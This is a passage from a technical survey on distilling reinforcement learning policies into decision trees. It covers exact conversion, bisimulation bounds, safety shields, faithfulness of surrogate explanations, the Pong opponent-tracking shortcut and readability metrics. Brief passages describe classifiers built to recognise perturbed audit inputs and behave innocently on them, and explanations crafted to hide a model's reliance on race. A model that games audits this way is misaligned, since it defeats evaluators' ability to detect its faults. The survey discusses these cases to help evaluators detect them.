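3. Otherwise, the same action wins in every state that reaches the node, so make the node a leaf with that action.

To apply the rules, the algorithm repeatedly checks whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution, which is fast. It creates a branch only if some state can reach it, so the tree is much smaller than it would be if the algorithm split on every unit at every node.

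In a small example, the network has one hidden unit, which outputs x₁ if x₁ is positive and zero otherwise. The outputs for the three actions are 0.001, 0 and the value of the hidden unit. Rule 1 splits the states at x₁ = 0. If x₁ is zero or negative, action 1 has the highest output, so this branch ends in a leaf. If x₁ is positive, rule 2 selects action 1 when x₁ is at most 0.001 and action 3 when it is larger. Two of the tree's three leaves therefore select action 1. A single test at 0.001 would have been enough, but the algorithm does not merge leaves.

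The result is an oblique tree with one action per leaf. Chang and colleagues call it a soft decision tree, but its tests have definite outcomes.

They prove that the tree and the network choose the same action for every input if both break ties the same way. They also prove that, for fixed numbers of inputs, layers and actions, the number of nodes grows at most polynomially with the width of the hidden layers. The degree of the polynomial is the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers. For the balancing task and a network with two hidden layers, doubling the width of both layers multiplies the bound by 2⁸, or 256. Going from 8 units per layer to 256, the width of Al-Tamari and Kadour's teacher, multiplies it by about 10¹². Actual trees may be far smaller than the bound, but conversion is most promising for small networks.

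Chang and colleagues tested the method on the underpowered car and the discrete balancing task. Each conversion took less than a minute. Tree size increased faster with network size on the balancing task, which has four state variables, than on the car task, which has two.

They then compared how long it takes to verify the network and the tree. With a single formula for the whole run and a limit of 60,000 seconds, they verified the smallest car network for up to 38 steps and its three-leaf tree for up to 64. On the balancing task, the same approach failed for every controller beyond 10 steps. Reachability analysis worked better, and was up to 21 times faster with the tree than with the network for 200 steps of the car task and up to twice as fast for 25 steps of the balancing task.

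The tree is faster to verify because its tests refer directly to the state, while a formula for the network needs an extra variable and an either-or condition for every hidden unit. But converting the network to a tree does not make verification easy. The balancing networks in the reachability comparison had only one or two hidden layers of eight units, and 25 steps last half a second in the standard simulation. The property required only that the pole be within 12 degrees of upright at the end.

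Exact conversion thus solves the transfer problem completely, but only for a limited class of networks, which excludes teachers with a continuous output, such as Al-Tamari and Kadour's. The tree also keeps every detail of the network, including those that don't affect its performance. Its tests combine all the state variables, and Chang and colleagues found that its regions become more complex as the network gets deeper, so even an exact copy can be unreadable.

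### Bounding the difference

An approximate surrogate can also support a proof about its teacher if the two never differ by more than the surrogate's control loop can tolerate. The proof treats the teacher as the surrogate plus a disturbance, which reverses the argument from quantisation error.

In the one-dimensional example, the eight-leaf tree stays safe under any disturbance of up to 0.675. It differs from the teacher u = −x by at most 0.125, so its safety proof extends to that teacher. The two-leaf tree tolerates only 0.3 but differs from the teacher by up to 0.5, so its proof does not extend. The check also detects the flawed teacher, because an eight-leaf tree fitted to it pushes with about 0.84 where the teacher does not push at all, and that difference is more than the tree can tolerate. However, the evaluator needs a bound on the difference in every state, which testing cannot provide.

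Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees*, bound a different gap, between a real system whose equations are unknown and a simplified model of it. They run the teacher in the system and use the recorded episodes to learn three things:

- an encoder that assigns each continuous state to one of finitely many discrete states
- the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one discrete state to another after each action
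- a distilled policy that chooses its action from the discrete state alone.

A model checker can then calculate the probability of failure in the discrete model, as in the blood bank example. Whether the result also holds in the real system depends on how similarly the model and the system behave, which Delgrange and colleagues measure using bisimulation.

Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels (such as "unsafe"), earn the same reward for each action, and move with the same probabilities to each group of bisimilar states. Bisimilar states have the same probability of failure and the same expected return under any policy that treats them alike. A learned model is never accurate enough for its states to be exactly bisimilar to the original ones, so Delgrange and colleagues use a distance between states that is zero when they are bisimilar and grows as their behaviour diverges.

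They cannot calculate this distance directly, but they can bound it using the model's errors. The transition loss, L_P, is the average difference between the real and the modelled probabilities of the next discrete state, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a property such as reaching an unsafe state, the bound is

average of |p(s) − p̄(s)| ≤ γ L_P / (1 − γ)

Here p(s) is the probability of reaching an unsafe state from s in the real system, p̄(s) is the same probability in the model, and γ is the discount factor. The average is over the states that the distilled policy visits in the long run. Both probabilities are discounted, so an event after t steps counts as γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a failure that is certain to happen at step 100 counts as only 0.37. The model can be wrong at every step, so the discounts γ + γ² + γ³ + … are summed, which gives the factor γ/(1 − γ). The bound for returns also includes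 the average error in the modelled rewards.

The bounds depend on three assumptions. The system's long-run behaviour must not depend on where it starts, which Delgrange and colleagues say is true of any task that restarts after each episode. The rewards must lie in a limited range. And the encoder must never map a safe and an unsafe state to the same discrete state, which they ensure by including the labels in each discrete state's code.

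*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) improves on the earlier training method, which reduced the model's errors only indirectly and, without special precautions, tended to assign every state to the same discrete state. The new method includes the errors in its training objective and distils policies up to ten times faster. The distilled policies recovered the performance of their teachers on five standard tasks. The table gives the reported results for γ = 0.99 and the bound that follows from each transition loss. "Failure" means reaching an unsafe state in the balancing and lander tasks, and missing the goal in the others.

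| Task | Discrete states | Transition loss | Bound on the difference in failure probability | Failure probability in the model (discounted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing | 512 | 0.40 | 39.6 | 3.2% |
| Underpowered car | 1,024 | 0.38 | 37.8 | 0% |
| Acrobot (two-link pendulum) | 8,192 | 0.65 | 64.3 | 0.2% |
| Lunar lander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 13.0 | 7.0% |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 53.4 | 3.5% |

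None of these bounds is informative, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. A bound of 0.01 would require a transition loss of about 0.0001. The 2021 paper reports losses between 0.2 and 0.6 for most of its models and describes them as upper bounds on the difference in behaviour, but its formula for safety properties multiplies these losses by γ/(1 − γ).

The models may be much better than the bounds suggest. Delgrange and colleagues estimate the transition loss by averaging 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the observed next state. This estimate is never too low on average, but it can be far too high. If the next state depends on a fair coin toss, even a perfect model has an estimated loss of 0.5.

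More data would not solve this problem, and a precise bound needs a lot of data in any case. The formula in the 2021 paper gives about 33,000 steps for estimating the loss to within 0.01 with 99.5% confidence. But an error of 0.01 in the loss changes the bound by 0.99, so estimating the bound itself to within 0.01 would take more than 300 million steps.

Averaging is another limitation. The 2021 paper gives a separate bound on how much the failure probabilities of two specific states can differ when both map to the same discrete state. This bound is inversely proportional to how often the policy visits them, so it is weakest in unusual situations, where rare failures are likely to occur.

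Both papers state that the guarantees hold only for the distilled policy, so even a tight bound would not cover the teacher. The 2023 paper adds that distillation can make a policy more robust, because the distilled policy acts the same way in states that behave almost identically, while the teacher may not. This is an advantage if the distilled policy replaces the teacher, but a teacher that stays in control may fail in situations that the distilled policy handles well.

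The method is therefore best seen as a way to verify a replacement when nobody has the system's equations. It does not produce a readable policy, because the encoder is a neural network.

### Restricting the network with a shield

Engineers can also keep the network and guarantee safety with a shield, a component that blocks actions that are too risky and lets the network choose among the rest. The guarantee holds whatever the network does, so nobody has to verify the network.

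Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute a shield from a safety property, a risk threshold ε and a finite model of the parts of the system that matter for safety. They define the risk of a state as the lowest probability of a violation within h steps that any policy could achieve. The risk of an action a in state s is the average risk of the states it can lead to:

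risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · risk(s′, h − 1)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and P(s, a, s′) is the probability of reaching each one. The formula assumes that the controller acts as safely as possible after this action. Each state then belongs to one of four categories:

- In a safe state, every action has a risk of at most ε, and the shield allows all of them.
- In a critical state, some actions exceed ε, and the shield blocks those.
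- In a dangerous state, every action exceeds ε, although no violation has happened yet. The shield allows only the action with the lowest risk.
- In an unsafe state, the system has already violated the property.

If the model is correct, ε is zero, and there is no time limit, a system that starts in a safe or critical state never violates the property. Every allowed action leads only to states from which the controller can avoid a violation with certainty.

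A positive threshold gives a much weaker guarantee, because it applies to each action separately. Suppose a state has one action that is always safe and another that fails 5% of the time and otherwise returns to the same state. With a threshold of 7.5%, which Rieder and colleagues use in one experiment, the shield allows the second action every time. A network that keeps choosing it has a 64% chance of failing within 20 steps. If the threshold is above zero, the evaluator should calculate the failure probability of the network and shield together.

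### Explaining the shield

A shield is usually a large table of states and allowed actions, which is no easier to understand than the network. Rieder and colleagues therefore convert the table into decision trees at two levels and add a third tree that shows what could go wrong. In their example, a vehicle is 4 metres from an obstacle and the operator wants to know why it is not allowed to keep its speed.

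1. The level 1 tree classifies the state. It is critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres.
2. The level 2 tree covers the states in that leaf and gives the allowed actions. Only braking is allowed because the distance is below 5 metres.
3. The level 3 tree shows the likely consequences of the blocked action. If the vehicle keeps its speed, it will be 2 metres from the obstacle at the next step, and even braking will then be too late.

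The trees at the first two levels reproduce the shield exactly. The level 3 tree contains the most probable sequences of events that end in a violation, enough of them for their total probability to reach the threshold.

Rieder and colleagues measured tree sizes for a simulated highway and for an aircraft that must follow the centre line of a taxiway. The level 2 sizes are averages over all level 2 trees.

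| Task | Size of the shield's table | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes at level 1 | Nodes at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 2 lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Highway, 2 lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
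| Taxiing, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Most of the reduction comes from replacing the table with a tree. On the hardest highway task, splitting the tree into levels reduces the number of nodes a reader needs to understand one situation from 555 to about 102. In three of the six cases, however, an average pair of level 1 and level 2 trees has slightly more nodes than the single tree. The trees can also use inputs that engineers supply, such as the distance to the nearest car in the same lane. Rieder and colleagues measured how understandable the trees are only by their size, and left a study with human readers for future work.

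The trees explain the shield's restrictions, such as why the vehicle is not allowed to keep its speed. But when the shield allows several actions, the trees don't explain why the network chooses one over the others.

### Shields for continuous systems

Rieder and colleagues' method needs a finite model, which continuous systems do not have. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into a grid of cells. It starts with all cells that satisfy the safety property and repeatedly removes any cell from which every action can lead outside the remaining set. Once no more cells can be removed, the shield allows only actions that keep the system within the set.

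In one example, a player has to keep a ball bouncing with as few hits as possible. A controller trained only to minimize hits never hit it, so the ball came to rest in all 10,000 test runs. A controller trained with the shield kept the ball bouncing in all 10,000 runs, averaging about 35 hits in 120 seconds.

This shield has 1,430,000 cells. Brorholt and colleagues compress it into an equivalent decision tree with 2,972 regions by merging neighbouring cells that have the same allowed actions. Describing the ball by its energy and velocity, instead of its position and velocity, reduces the size even more. A grid of 1,300 cells is then enough, and merging reduces it to 79 regions.

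However, these shields are not proven safe, because the tool simulates the system from only a few points in each cell to find which cells an action can lead to, and it can miss a dangerous transition. Brorholt and colleagues check the finished shield statistically. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.053% at 99% confidence. A proof would need to cover every state in each cell, as reachability analysis does.

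### Which claim each approach supports

| Approach | What the guarantee covers | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy the surrogate | The surrogate | Replacement |
| Convert the network into an identical tree | The tree and the teacher | Transfer, and explanation if people can read the tree |
| Bound the largest difference between the policies | The surrogate and the teacher | Transfer |
| Learn a discrete model with bisimulation bounds | The distilled policy | Replacement, if the bound is small enough |
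| Add a shield | Any controller, as long as the shield is active | None of the three, but the network no longer needs a safety proof of its own |

If the surrogate performs well enough, deploying it is usually the best choice, because it avoids the transfer problem and lets engineers repair the tree. If the network has to stay in control and engineers have a good model of the risks, a shield is the most practical option. It can enforce safety, but it does not show that the network is stable or explain its choices. Exact conversion is worth trying for small networks with discrete actions. If a paper verifies a surrogate but deploys the teacher without a shield or exact conversion, its proof provides no assurance about the deployed system.

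## What makes an explanation of a policy faithful

If the network stays in control and the surrogate only explains it, the surrogate has to represent the network correctly. Researchers call such an explanation faithful, but they disagree about what this requires. The surrogate might have to achieve the same return as the network, choose the same actions, follow the same trajectories, or use the same features of the situation in the same way. A surrogate can meet any one of these standards and still mislead its readers.

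### Four standards of faithfulness

Some researchers treat equal return as faithfulness in practice, though few openly define it that way. *ReShap*, for example, evaluates surrogates primarily by return but presents them as reflecting the agent's behaviour. This standard fails whenever a task has more than one good solution. In Bastani and colleagues' corridor example, the surrogate that always goes right earns nearly as much as the teacher, but someone reading it would wrongly expect the teacher to start by going right.

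The most common standard for faithfulness is that the surrogate takes the same actions as the original policy. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses DAgger to distil a tree "intended to faithfully replicate the agent's policy", then bases its explanations of the agent on that tree. But a surrogate that closely matches the policy in recorded states can still behave differently in the control loop. Al-Tamari and Kadour found that their tree closely matched its teacher's forces in identical recorded states but chattered in operation.

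They noticed the chattering because they also compared trajectories, which is a stricter test of how the two policies behave over time, but a trajectory does not show what the controller was responding to. In a deterministic game that always starts the same way, a fixed list of moves can reproduce an entire episode without any information about the screen. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) suggests that a real agent can come close to this. It used saliency maps, which show the parts of the image that affect a network's output, to examine a Pong agent. As the ball approached, the agent attended to little except its own paddle and did not track even the ball. The paper attributes this to the game's fully deterministic movements, which leave the agent little need to watch each frame.

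The strictest standard concerns the reasons for a policy's actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) studies robot policies that write out their reasoning, and distinguishes behavioural from mechanistic faithfulness. An evaluator can assess behavioural faithfulness from observed traces alone, but mechanistic faithfulness requires the written reasoning to be part of what causes the action, and confirming this takes interventions. A surrogate fitted to recorded actions cannot be mechanistically faithful, because its tests play no part in computing the teacher's action. Exact conversion comes closer, since it takes its tests from the network's own units. The most we can ask of a fitted surrogate is that it respond as the teacher does when some feature of the situation changes.

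A surrogate can choose actions for the same reasons as its teacher and still give a wrong impression of how the teacher behaves. In the one-dimensional example, the two-leaf tree and its teacher both push x towards zero because it is off target, but only the tree keeps oscillating.

Qian and Zhao (2025) point out in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* that similar reasons can also lead to different actions. They build on SILVER, a method that fits surrogates using Shapley values, which divide the credit for a decision among the input features. The original method assumed that states with similar Shapley values receive the same action. This works with two actions, but with nine, as in Ms. Pac-Man, a state can lie near several groups. Qian and Zhao therefore query the teacher for its action in each of these borderline states.

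### The Pong agents that watched the wrong paddle

The difference between copying actions and copying reasons matters most when two features nearly always change together. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pong. Its agents take as input the objects on the screen and the relations between them, such as distances, instead of pixels. A small network learned to play from these inputs, and VIPER distilled the network into a decision tree.

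In the game state examined, the tree chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the opponent follows the ball with a short delay, so its paddle's position closely tracks the ball's. In 100,000 frames of random play, the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent had a correlation of 99.6%. The paddle may be the more reliable guide because the ball flickers on the screen.

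This shortcut did not show up in the return. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's and ranges from −21 to 21. The original agents averaged 17.2. Delfosse and colleagues then trained new agents without the opponent in their inputs, and these averaged 17.5, a difference well within the variation between runs. But when the opponent was present but invisible, the original agents played no better than random ones, while the new agents could still play.

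Ordinary pixel-based networks failed the same test. Their importance maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that the networks were following the game as a person would. But the maps showed only which objects mattered, not how the networks used them.

The tree came from a different network, so it did not explain these pixel-based ones. The researchers used it to form a hypothesis, which they then tested directly on the pixel-based networks. A surrogate can therefore be valuable in an audit even if nobody can show that it is faithful.

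Hiding the opponent is not a perfect test, because an agent might fail simply because the screen looks unfamiliar. A better version keeps the opponent visible but makes it stand still after it returns the ball, which makes the game easier. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, a study with some of the same researchers, tried this on pixel-based agents from six training algorithms:

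| Training algorithm | Score in the normal game | Score when the opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |

Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily. The exception, IMPALA, had the second-lowest score in the normal game, so anyone choosing an agent by its return would have rejected it. Human players, by contrast, improved on the simplified versions of 13 out of 15 games, including Pong, after practising on the originals.

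*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested the flaw that Delfosse and colleagues describe as "previously unknown". It found signs that agents trained against an opponent that always tracks the ball generalise poorly because they use the opponent's paddle as an extra clue. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports the same reliance in very small networks. It adds little evidence of the flaw, but it confirms that networks trained without the opponent's position can win every game. Similar failures occur outside the original Atari software. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the games from scratch and found that modifying them after training usually lowered agents' scores.

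### Surrogates that hide the real reason

In Pong, the tree happened to reveal the shortcut, but a surrogate with high agreement could just as easily have hidden it. Suppose a teacher moves up when the opponent's paddle is higher than its own, and a surrogate moves up when the ball is higher than its own paddle. Suppose also that all positions are spread evenly over the height of the screen, that the agent's paddle moves independently of the other two objects, and that the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of 99.6%. The two policies then disagree only when the agent's paddle is between the ball and the opponent's paddle in height, which happens in about 2% of states. A reader would wrongly conclude from the surrogate that the agent follows the ball, even though the surrogate has 98% agreement with the teacher.

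An engineer could accidentally produce this surrogate by removing the opponent from only the surrogate's inputs, perhaps to make the tree simpler. This would hide the agent's fault without fixing it. Delfosse and colleagues fixed the fault by removing the opponent from the agent's inputs and retraining the agent.

Someone could also deliberately write an explanation that matches a model's decisions but hides the reasons for them. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) consider a model for bail decisions that uses race and gender, which people would find unacceptable. They show how to generate explanations that agree closely with such a model but mention only acceptable features correlated with race and gender. Domain experts who saw misleading explanations were more willing to trust the model. A high agreement score therefore does not rule out a surrogate designed to make the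 teacher look good.

### Perturbation tests

An evaluator can expose many of these surrogates by changing one feature and checking whether the teacher and the surrogate respond the same way. In the simplified Pong example, the evaluator could place the opponent's paddle at a random height, independent of the ball. The surrogate that relies on the ball would then disagree with the teacher whenever the agent's own paddle is in the middle of its three positions. This happens a third of the time, so agreement would fall from 98% to 67%. A surrogate that uses the opponent's paddle would still agree with the teacher in every state.

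According to Cheng and colleagues, researchers commonly test an explanation by removing the features or states it identifies as critical and measuring how far the agent's performance falls. They may also remove the supposedly unimportant ones, which should make little difference. Both tests examine the teacher itself, which is an advantage over agreement scores. But because they measure performance, they miss features that change the teacher's actions without changing its return.

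Comparing actions is a more direct way to test a surrogate. The evaluator takes recorded states, changes one variable and compares the two policies' actions. The most important variables to test are those the surrogate ignores. If changing one of them often changes the teacher's action, the surrogate has left out something the teacher uses. The test requires no new episodes, only two more policy evaluations per state.

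These tests have several weaknesses:

- The changed state may be impossible or very unusual, such as a pole whose angle and recorded motion contradict each other. The teacher's response to it may say little about normal operation.
- If the teacher can use either of two features, changing one at a time may have no effect. The evaluator has to change them together, and the number of combinations grows quickly.
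- The evaluator has to think of the right change. Importance maps alone did not lead anyone to freeze the Pong opponent.
- A dishonest developer can design the teacher to pass. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built biased classifiers that recognise artificially perturbed inputs and behave innocently on them.

Changes that could occur in real use, such as an opponent standing still, are the most convincing because they are less likely to confuse an honest teacher and harder for a dishonest one to detect.

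### When the surrogate outperforms its teacher

A surrogate that gets more reward than its teacher is a successful replacement but an inaccurate explanation. It may have left out the faults that an auditor most needs to see, as the two-leaf tree did with the flawed teacher in the previous section.

Papers on explanation do not always treat it as a problem when a surrogate outperforms the original policy. Qian and Zhao chose a decision tree for their study with human readers because it had outperformed the original policy network. That is a good reason to deploy the tree, but a poor reason to use it to teach people about the network. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues set a better target. They want the surrogate's return divided by the original network's to be close to 1, so a surrogate with 150% of the network's return is as far off as one with 50%.

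When a surrogate outperforms its teacher, the evaluator can use it to find the teacher's likely mistakes. If the value estimates are accurate, these are in the states where the loss V − Q is negative. Publishing a list of those states with the surrogate would restore much of the information that the smoothing removed.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also use surrogates to find faults in the teacher. Many control tasks are symmetric, so a good rule for a robot leaning left should also work, when mirrored, for one leaning right. They take a rule from the surrogate, mirror it, and use it in place of the teacher in the mirrored region. If the return rises, the teacher was handling that region badly. With ORCAID's rules, this search found an improvement 61% of the time for a simulated swimming robot, with a best gain of 4.2%. For the half-cheetah robot, the figures were 14% and 2.9%. The search finds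 only asymmetries that reduce reward, so it would not have found the Pong shortcut.

Distillation methods that give more weight to high-stakes states might also discard the teacher's quirks, depending on how they calculate the weights. Suppose a leaf covers 20 states. In 15 ordinary states, the teacher pushes left and VIPER gives each one a weight of 1. In the other five, the teacher has an odd habit of pushing right.

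- If the teacher's value function rates both pushes as equally good in the five odd states, their weight is zero. VIPER never samples them for training, so even a very large tree has no reason to show the habit.
- If the value function wrongly predicts that pushing left there would lose 10 points, each odd state has a weight of 10. Together they outweigh the ordinary states by 50 to 15, and the leaf pushes right everywhere. The tree then exaggerates the habit.
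- If the method maximises advantage and has accurate values, it chooses left wherever pushing right is a mistake. It corrects the teacher on purpose.

VIPER's Pong tree preserved the agent's quirk of watching the opponent, probably because the agent won its points that way, so the shortcut determined its actions in high-stakes states. Quirks that don't reduce reward are more likely to disappear. For example, if an automatic transmission changes gear too often, a method that weights each state by the actual loss would not penalize a tree for omitting the extra changes. An evaluator could test a distillation method by planting a known quirk in a teacher, distilling the teacher with and without weights, and checking which trees show the quirk.

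### What studies of prediction models add

Two recent papers examine faithfulness for supervised models, which predict a number or a category but do not control anything. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) asks whether a surrogate that matches a network also captures what makes the network accurate. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92, but its R² against the actual costs was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model fitted directly to the data.

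As a share of the variance, the surrogate's squared distance from the network is 0.08, and the network's squared distance from the actual costs is 0.13. If the network's predictions vary about as much as the costs do, the surrogate's distance from the costs can be anywhere from √0.13 − √0.08 to √0.13 + √0.08. Its R² against the actual costs could then be anywhere between 0.59 and 0.99, so a fidelity of 0.92 hardly limits how well the surrogate predicts the actual costs.

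The insurance result is nonetheless surprising. A linear fit to the network and a linear fit to the data should differ only by the linear part of the network's error. To lower R² from 0.78 to 0.67, that part would have to make up about 0.11 of the network's total error of 0.13. A linear correction would then raise the network's R² to about 0.98. Training normally removes errors this easy to correct, so the result may partly reflect how Eshbaugh fitted or tested the models.

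A second experiment resembles the better-than-teacher problem. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range, and again fitted a linear surrogate. The surrogate predicted prices much less accurately than the network in this range, but more accurately for the highest incomes, which were not in the network's training data. Its fidelity was about 0.65 in both cases, so the score did not reflect this reversal.

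For policies, Eshbaugh's result implies that the small part of the teacher's behaviour that a surrogate misses can be the part that makes the teacher good or dangerous. The effect may be stronger than in prediction, because a policy's errors also change the states it encounters later. The result is not an objection to measuring explanations by fidelity, because a surrogate meant to show what the network does should be compared with the network, even where the network is wrong.

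*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares eight ways of measuring whether an explanation of a single prediction is faithful. These explanations name the features that mattered or give each feature a score. The paper shows that different criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

Suppose a braking controller's preference for braking is 0.6 if the camera or the radar detects an obstacle, plus 0.4 if the road is wet. Both sensors detect an obstacle and the road is wet, so the preference is 1.0.

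| Explanation | Preference with only this feature | Preference without this feature |
|---|---|---|
| The camera detected an obstacle | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| The road is wet | 0.4 | 0.6 |

One criterion is sufficiency, which is how much of the preference remains if the controller has only the named feature. The camera scores higher on this. The wet road scores higher on comprehensiveness, which is how far the preference falls without the feature. Removing the camera lowers the preference less because the radar still detects the obstacle.

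Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither criterion is a faulty measurement. Everyone agrees that an explanation should describe the model accurately, but "the camera detected an obstacle" could mean that the camera's signal was enough or that it was necessary. The right test depends on which meaning applies where people use the explanation. Their example is the notice in which American lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Legal rules and the purpose of the notice help determine what those reasons mean, and therefore how to test them.

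The same ambiguity affects a surrogate tree. If a path in the tree tests the camera and ends in "brake", a reader might conclude that the car brakes whenever the camera detects an obstacle, or that it would not brake with the camera covered. An engineer planning for sensor failures needs to know whether the second claim is true, so the evaluator should test that one. For a policy, the evaluator also has to decide how much to count each of the many states the tree covers, and whether to compare only the next action or everything that follows from it. Shanklin and colleagues did not have to make these choices.

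### Should anyone explain the network at all?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (Rudin, 2019) rejects surrogate explanations for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched the original model everywhere could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and a reader who cannot tell which cases those are has little reason to trust it in any particular case. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, especially when the inputs are structured and meaningful.

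Much of this applies to control. A surrogate that matches the policy's action 90% of the time would misdescribe about 50 decisions in a 500-step episode. The inputs in many control tasks are meaningful quantities such as angles and speeds, and small trees can solve some of these tasks perfectly. Delfosse and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from Pong and call for agents that are transparent by design. Their tree agents learned the same kind of shortcut as the networks, but people could see the shortcut in the trees and remove it.

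Rudin's objection applies when a surrogate explains a network that is still in control, but not when engineers replace the network with the distilled tree.

Defenders of surrogate policies have a practical argument and a philosophical one. The practical argument is that an auditor may have to examine a network someone else has already deployed, and that on some tasks no readable model performs well enough to replace it. For example, the half-cheetah tree of Bastani and colleagues performed well but was too large to read.

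In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) argues that a surrogate can give people a real understanding of a network even though it works differently inside and does not match the network everywhere. Scientists routinely learn in the same way from models they know to be false in some respects, such as a frictionless pendulum.

An imperfect surrogate can still explain a policy, but like any idealised model, it is useful only for questions that its omissions do not affect. A frictionless model of a pendulum gives a good estimate of how long one swing takes, but it cannot predict when the pendulum will stop. An engineer can learn from a small decision tree roughly how a network balances a pole, but cannot use the tree to rule out rare faults in the network, because a small tree tends to omit them.

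## Testing whether people can read and predict the surrogate

A surrogate can perform well, have a safety proof and represent its teacher correctly, yet explain nothing because nobody can read it. The tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted for the half-cheetah robot has 9,757 nodes, of which 4,878 are tests and the rest are leaves. Reading every test once would take almost seven hours at five seconds per test.

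Working out what this tree does in one state is much quicker. If the tree were perfectly balanced, each path would have 12 or 13 tests, which a patient reader could trace in about a minute. Whether the tree is readable therefore depends on what the reader wants from it.

### Two meanings of simulatability

Simulatability is a person's ability to work out a policy's action from the model itself. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler and colleagues take the idea from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who used it to mean either how easily a person can reproduce the calculation that leads from a given state to an action or how easily a person can read the whole policy.

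An operator who wants to know why the controller just braked only has to trace one path through the tree, while an auditor who wants to know whether it ever does anything dangerous has to read the whole tree. The half-cheetah tree might serve the operator, but it is useless to the auditor. A tiny neural network can be harder to trace for a single action, because every action depends on all its weights, but easier to read in full, because it may have only a few dozen of them. Lipton argued for this reason that a compact network can be easier to read than a very deep tree.

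### Measuring readability without readers

Studies with human readers are expensive, and their results depend on who the readers are. Kohler and colleagues therefore propose two automatic measurements. They use the time needed to compute one action as a proxy for the effort of tracing a decision, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it.

If taken directly, these measurements would partly reflect the software, because a network can use fast matrix operations that a tree cannot. Kohler and colleagues therefore first translate every policy into plain Python code that performs one operation at a time. They call this unfolding. For the underpowered car, an unfolded linear policy calculates a score for each of three actions and takes the action with the highest. The score for pushing left is 0.969p − 30.83v + 0.575, where p is the car's position and v its velocity.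 At p = −0.5 and v = 0.01, the scores for pushing left, not pushing and pushing right are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the car pushes right. Checking this by hand takes six multiplications, six additions or subtractions and two comparisons.

Unfolding was necessary because, without it, policies of the same type had almost the same measurements whatever their size. Earlier user studies had found that a tree's size does affect how interpretable it is.

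Kohler and colleagues applied the method to about 40,000 policies. They distilled trained networks from a public collection into linear policies, ordinary and oblique trees of five sizes each, and small neural networks of four sizes. The 16 tasks ranged from balancing a pole to playing Atari games, but only about 400 of the policies were for Atari games.

Trees computed their actions faster than networks, but networks could be smaller than trees with a similar number of parameters. A small network offered the best compromise between return and readability on the lunar lander task, and a tree did in Pong. Simpler policies did not always earn less. On the lunar lander task, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing return, and in Pong only policies above a minimum level of readability solved the game. But none of the distilled policies solved Seaquest, which has 180 state variables.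 The number of state variables was the best predictor of both measurements, so the task may limit readability more than the distillation method does.

Kohler and colleagues conclude that their measurements agree with user studies, but this is only partly true. They tested no readers themselves and relied on published studies, mostly of classifiers rather than control policies. Participants in those studies found decision trees easier to understand than models built from equations, such as linear formulas, oblique trees and networks. The time measurement agrees with this, at least for trees and networks. The size measurement can favour networks, which Kohler and colleagues count as support for Lipton's argument. Two measurements that favour different models could match almost any result from human readers, so the agreement with user studies is weak validation.

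The operations that take a computer longer also differ from those that take a person longer. A processor multiplies by 30.83 about as fast as it compares two numbers, whereas most people need a calculator for the multiplication. The unfolded programs refer to the state variables as s[0] and s[1], so the measurements don't depend on whether a reader knows what the variables mean.

### Parameter counts and language models as judges

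Most papers on distillation only count nodes or parameters. This is quick and identifies trees that are too large to read, like the half-cheetah tree, but Kohler and colleagues object that a person who traces one decision visits only a small part of a tree.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use a more detailed count for ORCAID, their method with oblique trees and linear leaves. They add the number of coefficients in the conditions, the number of times the rules use a condition, and the number of coefficients in the action formulas. ORCAID's two rules for the underpowered car score 5 + 6 + 5 = 16. Every number counts equally, so a weighted sum with three coefficients scores the same as three fixed actions, although the fixed actions are far easier to read.

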